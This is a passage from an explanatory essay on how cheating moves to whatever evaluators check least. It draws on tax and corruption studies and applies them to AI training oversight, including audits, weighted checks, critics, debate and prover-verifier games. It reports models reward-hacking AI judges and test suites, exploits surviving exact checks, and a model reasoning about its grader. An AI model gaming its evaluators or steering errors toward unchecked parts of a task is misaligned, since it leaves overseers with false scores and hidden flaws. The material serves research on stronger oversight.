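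Firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue they reported. In one sample notice, the taxpayer's revenue figure was $190,500 and the tax authority's was $255,300. If a profitable firm had accepted the higher figure and changed nothing else, it would have owed about $13,800 more in tax. If it had responded as firms did on average, it would have raised its reported revenue by about $60,300 and its reported costs by about $57,900, and owed only about $500 more.

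The authority needed a full audit to tell whether the added costs were genuine. Firms favoured costs that were hard to verify, such as legal and consulting fees, over production costs, and they changed the line "Other Administrative Costs" most often.

Some firms may have honestly forgotten to report part of their business, both revenue and costs. Carrillo and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the changes. The discrepancies were often above $50,000, and 28% of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue at all. If firms had forgotten part of their business, that part should have had a profit rate similar to the rest, but the two rates were uncorrelated. Carrillo and colleagues can't rule out every other explanation, and conclude only that at least some of the new costs were probably fake.

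Their model suggests why firms had hidden revenue first. Auditors look for firms with unusually low profits relative to revenue. Inflating costs makes a firm look less profitable, whereas underreporting revenue can make it look like a smaller firm with normal profitability. Once the authority could see revenue, inflating costs became the better option, despite the added risk of an audit.

Carrillo and colleagues present this as an example of the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. They also cite Dean Yang's research on customs in the Philippines, where enforcement against one way of avoiding duty led importers to use another.

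### Indonesian village roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studies road building in 608 Javanese villages, with a government audit agency as the evaluator. Each village received money to cover a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, and an elected team bought the materials and hired workers. The agency normally audited about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen subdistricts, Olken arranged for it to audit every project in the study, and villages learned this before construction began.

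To measure theft, engineers dug holes in the finished roads and estimated how much material the villages had used. Others on the team asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much sand and rock is normally lost during construction. The team treated any reported spending it could not account for as missing.

The table shows the gaps between what villages reported and what Olken's team estimated.

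| | Normal audit risk | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending on the road | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Prices | −1.8% | −1.6% |
| Quantities | 27.6% | 20.7% |

Villages reported accurate prices but inflated quantities. An official can steal the same amount by adding 20% to either, but an auditor can check the price of gravel much more easily than the amount of gravel in a road. This is better evidence than the tax comparisons for the claim that people cheat where it is harder to check, because the same people could have inflated either the price or the quantity on the same project.

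Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, although the estimate ranged from about five to nine points depending on the method and was not always statistically significant. Villages that the agency audited only after construction improved about as much as those it also audited during the work, so the reduction seems to have come from the threat of an audit and not from corrections by the auditors.

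Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. Auditors reported problems in 90% of these villages, but most were faults such as missing receipts or irregular purchasing, which seldom prove theft. Even with every project audited, the share of theft that went undetected remained well above zero.

The auditors inspected the accounts and the road but did not ask whether the workers were related to officials. Relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. In the survey, 30% of households had someone working on the project.

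Olken thinks it somewhat more likely that officials hired relatives out of favouritism than because they trusted them to do good work. Audits did not have the same effect on the hiring of other people with many social ties, and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid jobs. He calls this evidence suggestive, not definitive.

If it was favouritism, the cheating moved to something not especially hard to check, since neighbours would often have known who was related to whom and the auditors could have asked them. Indonesian officials may simply have moved to something the auditors weren't looking at, unlike the Ecuadorian firms, which moved to costs that took a full audit to verify.

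Another part of Olken's experiment suggests that the evaluator's motives can matter more than the cost of checking. In some villages, his team sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials did not. Villagers seemed, if anything, to know more about missing materials than missing wages. Olken suggests that workers came to defend their own pay, while nobody had the same personal interest in the amount of gravel. The effect on wages was smaller where more workers came from outside the village and so could not attend.

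### From taxpayers to trained models

A firm can write any number on any line of its tax return, so all lines are about equally easy to falsify and differ mainly in the risk of getting caught. In training, it also matters how likely the model is to come across an exploit. This may be why the cost of checking predicts cheating well on tax returns, while experiments that planted errors in evaluators found many exploits that anyone could recognize. Matching a return against an employer's report is also cheap and accurate, whereas a cheap AI judge may accept a single colon as an answer.

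Taxpayers also face a deterrent that ordinary training scores do not give models. If someone caught hiding income must pay the tax plus a fine equal to the tax, hiding it saves money on average only when the chance of getting caught is below 50%. A model usually scores zero for a failed program whether it cheated or made an honest mistake, so getting caught cheating brings no extra penalty.

Indonesian officials changed their behaviour because they expected an audit. Training changes a policy through the scores it receives, so a check works only if it affects those scores, even if it is announced. A monitor that detects cheating but leaves the score unchanged resembles the notices that most Ecuadorian firms ignored. This difference between people and models may shrink as models become more capable, because a model that reasons about its grader, as Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes did in training,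 could respond to the threat of a check or work out which parts of a task nobody checks.

Displacement doesn't depend on fear or foresight, so it should carry over more easily. In the earlier example, training on the hard task ended with 48% correct outputs, 11% obvious errors and 41% subtle errors. If the developer repeats the training with an added check that catches every subtle error, the formula gives 79% correct outputs, 17% obvious errors and 3% subtle errors. Correct outputs replace most of the eliminated subtle errors, and obvious errors replace the rest.

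The result is much worse if the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose only 0.5% of outputs are correct before training, instead of 5%, and the two kinds of error keep their proportions. The added check then cuts subtle errors from 73% to 12%, but obvious errors rise from 19% to 61%, and correct outputs rise only from 8% to 27%. About 70% of the probability removed from subtle errors moves to obvious ones. This is closer to what happened in Ecuador, where firms offset nearly all of the extra revenue. In this example, the probability moves to errors that are easier to check because those are the only other errors the policy makes.

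In the training experiments described earlier, the closest parallel to Ecuador is the small Llama model that became less accurate when Lamparth and colleagues penalized long answers. The model had no information about what its evaluator could observe and faced no fine, so displacement does not seem to require either.

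## How to design oversight when checking is costly

Reviewers can rarely check everything thoroughly, so developers have to choose where reviewers spend their time. It is better to start from the damage that missed errors do than to follow the allocation claim, under which the time should go where checking takes the most effort.

### Where the next hour should go

Suppose that each week an AI agent produces fₖ wrong outputs of type k, and that each one does harm hₖ if it gets through. Reviewers who spend time bₖ on each output of that type miss a share mₖ(bₖ) of the wrong ones. The expected damage is then

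D = f₁h₁m₁(b₁) + f₂h₂m₂(b₂) + …

Reviewers should spend the next hour where it lowers D most. If they spread an extra hour over all outputs of one type, D falls by roughly the share of those outputs that are wrong, times the harm of each miss, times how fast the miss rate falls with extra time. The time needed for a complete check is not part of this calculation.

The table gives an invented example. Reviewers now spend ten hours a week on each type of work and have ten more hours to assign. Harm is in thousands of dollars.

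| | Code changes | Data analyses | Research arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs per week (wrong ones) | 100 (10) | 20 (5) | 2 (1) |
| Harm per missed error | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Time per output now | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Miss rate now | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Expected damage now | 5 | 30 | 45 |
| Miss rate with ten more hours | 30% | 30% | 85% |
| Damage prevented by those hours | 2 | 15 | 2.5 |

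The extra ten hours should go to the data analyses, where they prevent six times as much harm as they would in the research arguments. The research arguments take by far the longest to check and cause more than half of the damage, but more time hardly helps reviewers find their flaws. A method that cut the miss rate for research arguments to 50% in the same ten hours would prevent damage of 20, and the research arguments should then come first. A better method of checking therefore helps more than additional hours where misses are frequent and extra time barely reduces them.

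### Why some thorough checks should be random

The rule assumes that the number of wrong outputs of each type is fixed. But if the reviewers' verdicts are also used as training scores, the model's errors will shift towards whatever the reviewers don't check, much as Ecuadorian firms shifted from hiding revenue to inflating costs.

Suppose reviewers have time to check either the calculations in a data analysis or its source data, but not both. They miss 10% of errors in the part they check and 90% in the other part, and the model initially makes both kinds of error equally often. If they always check the calculations, they miss half of all errors at first. Training then makes data errors about 55 times as common as calculation errors, by the earlier formula with β at 0.2, and the reviewers miss 89% of the errors that remain. If they instead toss a coin for each analysis, they miss 50% of both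 kinds. Training then favours neither kind, and the miss rate stays at 50%. The coin toss takes no extra time, but it works only if the model cannot tell which part the reviewers will check.

Developers also need random checks to estimate the miss rates in the rule. A reviewer who re-examines only suspicious work learns little about errors that look fine. If a thorough check of 100 randomly chosen approved outputs finds no errors, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of approved outputs are wrong. To estimate the miss rate, the developer also needs a sample of rejected outputs, and both estimates depend on the accuracy of the thorough check. A small random sample will usually not include a rare disaster, so every output that could do great damage needs to be checked.

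### Auditing the evaluator before training

A developer can look for an evaluator's weaknesses before any model can exploit them. Arunkumar and colleagues did this for the evaluators in their explanation task. For 60 cases, they prepared explanations of known quality. Some were accurate, while others were incomplete or padded, gave the wrong decision, or cited only irrelevant features. They then measured each evaluator's selection error s (how often it preferred the worse explanation) and whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

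In their first set of runs, the true score that training cost the model roughly followed

damage ≈ β × s × u,

where u is the share of training steps that had any effect on the model, which a short pilot run can estimate. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic evaluators and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For one run with the evaluator that rewarded padding, s was 0.209 and u was 0.55, so the formula gives 0.21. The actual loss was 0.20. That is not independent evidence, because the researchers had fitted the formula to data that included this run. In the second implementation, both constants were less than a third as large. A developer can therefore use such an audit to compare evaluators, but not to forecast how much harm one will do.

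The audit corrected the researchers' expectation that the model would exploit their AI judge. They had expected this because, when training began, the judge gave an average score of 0.88 to explanations whose true average was 0.73. On the prepared examples, however, the judge preferred the worse explanation only 9% of the time and scored slightly too low on average. Training against it did no measurable harm, though they tried this only once.

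Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers who must choose between evaluators to prefer those that err on the pessimistic side. But this advice holds only up to a point. In the earlier worked example, an evaluator that rejected 60% of correct outputs left the model producing mostly subtle errors.

An audit like this covers only the exploits somebody thought of. The researchers included padded explanations because they suspected padding would work, but few people would have thought to try a single colon. The audit also needs a reliable reference standard. Removing one important rule from an evaluator's copy of the rules changed about 10% of all possible decisions, and nobody could have noticed this without the complete set.

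### Occasional exact checks

Sometimes an exact check exists but is impractical to use on every output. Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional exact checks could rescue training on sums. They used a flawed evaluator for most training steps and the exact one for the rest.

An exact check at one step in ten was mostly enough to fix a plateau, but it only slightly slowed a collapse. Preventing the collapse took an exact check at every second step.

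Even the successful runs mostly failed to remove the exploit. The models learned to solve the sum and also to include whatever the flawed evaluator rewarded. That evaluator then accepted every answer, so the model learned only from the exact steps. This is good enough if the aim is to teach addition, but a developer who later used the flawed evaluator to monitor the model would get no warning of wrong answers, because the evaluator would accept those too.

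### Audits with a price

In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Rui Wang (2026) put a price on every check and studied how few a developer needs to buy. In one experiment, a small language model solved arithmetic problems that came with a suggestion from a "classmate", which was right only 30% of the time. The model's answers received a cheap score, half of which came from an estimate of whether the answer was correct and half from whether the model copied the suggestion. The developer could also buy an exact check of any answer.

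| Training score | Share of answers checked exactly | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap score only | 0% | 32% |
| Exact result replaces the cheap score when available | 5% | 32% |
| Exact result replaces the cheap score when available | 20% | 45% |
| Cheap score with weighted correction | 5% | 97% |
| Exact result only | 100% | 98% |

The weighting makes the difference. Let g be the cheap score, Y the exact result (1 or 0) and ρ the probability of a check. An unchecked answer gets g, and a checked one gets

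g + (Y − g)/ρ.

Suppose a wrong answer has a proxy score of 1 and the probability of an exact check, ρ, is 5%. If the exact result simply replaces the proxy score, the answer gets 1 in 95% of cases and 0 in the rest. The average is 0.95, so the exploit still gets almost the full score. With the weighted correction, a checked answer gets 1 − 1/0.05 = −19, which brings the average to the true value, 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0. Like a fine for tax evasion, the correction has to be larger when checks are rarer.

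Rare checks also make the scores noisier. The correction adds a variance of (1/ρ − 1)(Y − g)², so the squared error of the approximate score is multiplied by 19 when the checking rate ρ is 5% and by 99 when it is 1%. Making the approximate score more accurate reduces this noise. When Wang recalibrated that score using earlier exact checks, the model learned faster.

Wang also tried concentrating the checks on answers whose scores seemed least reliable. Accuracy averaged 94.2% over training, only slightly better than the 93.8% from spreading almost the same number of checks evenly at random.

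These results come from a model with half a billion parameters and three runs per method. Wang used 4,096 exact checks to build the proxy score, on top of about 1,300 during training. The exploit was easy to recognize, and a program could check every answer without error. Where even the more thorough check makes mistakes, the weighting makes those mistakes count for more too.

Egashira and colleagues did not weight their exact steps, which may be one reason they needed so many to prevent a collapse. The tasks and training methods were different, so this is only a guess.

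### Repairing weak tests

When an audit finds a weak test suite, a developer can ask an AI model to write the missing tests. Rajan tried this on tasks from SWE-bench Verified whose tests had accepted an exploit. A useful new test has to pass on the accepted fix and fail on the exploit. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result on the accepted fix, 65 (61.9%) failed on it, so adding them would have made the suite reject correct work. Typical faults were importing from the wrong place and asserting the opposite of the function's documented behavior.

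AI judges did not reliably catch the bad tests. Rajan asked one judge whether each new test would block its exploit, then ran the tests to check. The judge answered yes in 61 cases that running the test could settle, and it was right in 31 of them. In another 14, the accepted fix failed the test, and in the remaining 16, both the fix and the exploit passed. In one set of repairs, the judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks were fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one.

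Repair worked much better once Rajan accepted only tests that had been run on both versions. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's training data and for all 23 exploited tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2. Auditing a sample of NVIDIA's training data cost $2.51 in AI use, and all nine wrong fixes in it received a working test. By the rule for allocating effort, repairs like these should come early because they prevent a good deal of harm for very little money.

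However, a repaired suite blocks only the exploits that somebody has found. It may also reject correct programs that differ from the accepted fix. Rajan ran the new tests for eight DeepSWE tasks on 437 patches that had passed before, and the tests rejected 31. Model reviewers had already judged 12 of these wrong, but nobody had reviewed the other 19.

Repeating the cycle of attack and repair may help with undiscovered exploits. Rajan cites a project that did this for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and cut Claude Opus 5's rate of successful attacks from 69.9% to 12.1%.

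### AI critics

Besides making better use of existing kinds of checks, developers can try to make checking easier. An AI critic can point out possible errors in an answer so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for them. Finding Bloch's bug takes luck or experience, but if a critic points out that the sum of two positions can exceed the largest allowed number, a programmer can confirm it by reading one line.

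In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained a critic, CriticGPT, on programs with planted bugs. On code with naturally occurring model errors, contractors preferred its reviews to human ones 63% of the time. But it reported more trivial and imaginary bugs than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but raised more false alarms, and the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

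A critic is useful only if the evaluator checks what it reports. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it. In some conditions, a critic then agreed or disagreed. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

The critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct answers about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also checked the answer less often after receiving criticism, and relied on the criticism without testing it.

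A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A developer can therefore run a fairly small trial first to check whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, however, so they present these two conditions as a hypothesis. They also tested only tasks that a program can grade.

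Adding more judges of the same kind helps much less. *SLMJury* (2026) compared single AI judges with panels of three. The best panel was right only slightly more often than the best single judge (89.61% vs. 89.55%), because the leading judges mostly made the same mistakes.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and others proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's errors, so the judge has to settle only the points they disagree on.

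In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates on 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. For instance, a participant who wrongly believed that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed might have to decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only funded early research. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with the wrong general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

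Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for an answer it had been assigned, right or wrong, accuracy did not improve (51% before and 49% after). Groups of judges who combined their verdicts by weighted voting improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. Despite these gains, single judges still chose the wrong one of two answers more than 40% of the time, so their verdicts would be a poor training signal.

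Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but a change that size could easily be due to chance.

AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant. This is a problem for using debate in training, because only AI judges can judge at the scale training requires.

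Researchers have begun to train models with debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, a second criticizes it, and the first replies before an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe the work as the first evidence that debate training leads to less exploitation than ordinary training on an AI judge's scores. They also cite another 2026 experiment in which debate training improved mathematical accuracy but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

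### Breaking a task into parts

Reviewers who cannot judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge its parts. One of Wang's experiments suggests how much this can save. An agent chose between two actions, and the right choice depended on several hidden events, each with two possible outcomes. Misjudging any one event reversed the answer. The agent could learn from checks on the final result, which cost 1 each, or on the individual events, which cost 0.1 each.

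If each event follows its early warning sign with correlation μ, checking an event gives a signal of strength μ, while checking only the final result of k events gives a signal of strength μᵏ. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the signal strength. With μ at 0.6 and one event, both methods needed about 480 examples. With four events, checking the events took about 600 examples and checking only the final result took about 21,000. At the stated prices, checking only the final result cost 87 times as much.

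Checking the parts could not fully replace checking the result. Agents that learned from the events but never saw a verified result did no better than guessing, because they had no way to learn which combination of events counted as success.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that decomposing AI safety assessments into parts will solve the problem. Some parts, such as deciding how much an experiment on a substitute model reveals about the real agent, will still require judgements on which experts disagree. They accept that decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

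Combining the parts is also hard. The findings in a safety assessment are uncertain and may share a flaw, like the ten papers in the earlier example. They therefore can't be combined like the steps of a deductive argument, which guarantee the conclusion if they all hold. Suppose an assessment relies on three studies, each with a 10% chance of being misleading, and is wrong only if all three mislead. The chance of that is 0.1% if the studies are independent, but at least 5% if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false and whose failure would make all three misleading. Bowkis and colleagues say no existing protocol handles this satisfactorily.

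One proposal for reducing the burden on reviewers is to have an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies designed to be as informative as possible. Developers would score these studies by testing how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone. Reviewers would then have less to read and fewer dependencies to untangle, but the condensed studies could still repeat a mistake that runs through the original research.

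### Training models to write checkable answers

Another way to make checking easier is to train the model to explain its answers so that a weaker evaluator can check them. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others did this with a *prover-verifier game*. One model, the prover, writes solutions to mathematics problems. Sometimes its task is to be an honest prover and give a correct, convincing solution, and sometimes it is to give a wrong solution that looks convincing. A smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. Ideally, the verifier learns to accept every correct solution from the honest prover and reject every wrong solution, however convincing it looks.

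Training made the solutions easier to check but less often correct. The trained model solved about 60% of primary-school problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by training two separate models. The solver learned only to find the right answer, and the translator learned to rewrite the solver's solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. When Kim and Lee trained a single model to do both jobs, using a method like Kirchner's, it was right on only 22.3%.

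The paper does not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. It reports only that the solutions became shorter and better organized, and that learning to fool the verifier took longer by the second round of training. Training the verifier also requires an answer key, so the method can work on tasks without one only if the skill learned on tasks with one carries over.

Explanations can also make errors harder to catch. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges that read images and text. When a wrong answer came with a plausible explanation, the judges rejected it about 13 percentage points less often on average. They accepted more than a third of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without the explanation. Explanations written to persuade had no greater effect than ordinary ones. A developer who asks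 for explanations therefore has to train or test the evaluator on convincing explanations of wrong answers, as the prover-verifier game does.

### Tasks that stay uncheckable

For some tasks, none of these methods may lower the miss rate enough. A developer could then train a model only on tasks that evaluators can check and hope that the skills carry over to the rest. Because nobody would score the uncheckable tasks, training could not directly reward mistakes in them.

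Bowkis and colleagues consider a developer who wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. Nobody can reliably grade such designs, so the developer instead trains the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. To predict them well, the model may have to learn what makes other models honest or dishonest, which should also help it design experiments.

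They object that the training can be no better than the existing tests. If those tests do not measure honesty well, the model will learn to predict a flawed measure. To confirm that the skill has carried over, the developer also needs a way to grade the experiments, and the original problem was the lack of one. They also reject the argument that models already do well on some tasks without clear criteria, such as writing. People can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train for it directly, and success there is little evidence about tasks that people judge badly.

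Bad behavior can generalize too. Rajan cites research in which models that had learned to exploit coding tests went on to misbehave in other ways. If the tests on checkable tasks are weak, a developer who relies on generalization may spread the exploit to work where nobody can detect it.

The alternative is to improve the training signal on the hard tasks themselves. The simplest ways are to choose and train reviewers carefully, make agents point out their most important decisions, and have experts revise their judgements in structured rounds. Bowkis and colleagues think these steps would probably not be enough, because human judgement is limited however well it is organized. They think debate and decomposition are more promising, although they have the problems of judgement and recombination described above.

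The two approaches overlap. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to find out whether training on easier tasks has worked. Researchers could develop a theory of generalization good enough to predict the outcome, or they could learn to evaluate the hard tasks. The second requires the better oversight that training on easier tasks was meant to avoid, but evaluating only a sample might be enough. A slow debate or an expert panel could be impractical for producing every training score but still feasible as an occasional test of whether the model's skills have carried over to the hard tasks.

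To compare the approaches, Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot. Researchers would train or supervise a model using only non-experts, then ask experts how well it had worked. They could also use research problems that scientists solved after the model's training data ends, so that researchers have answers the model was not trained on. Both designs measure success on tasks that somebody can check, so applying the results to tasks that nobody can check would still depend on both the oversight method and the model generalizing.
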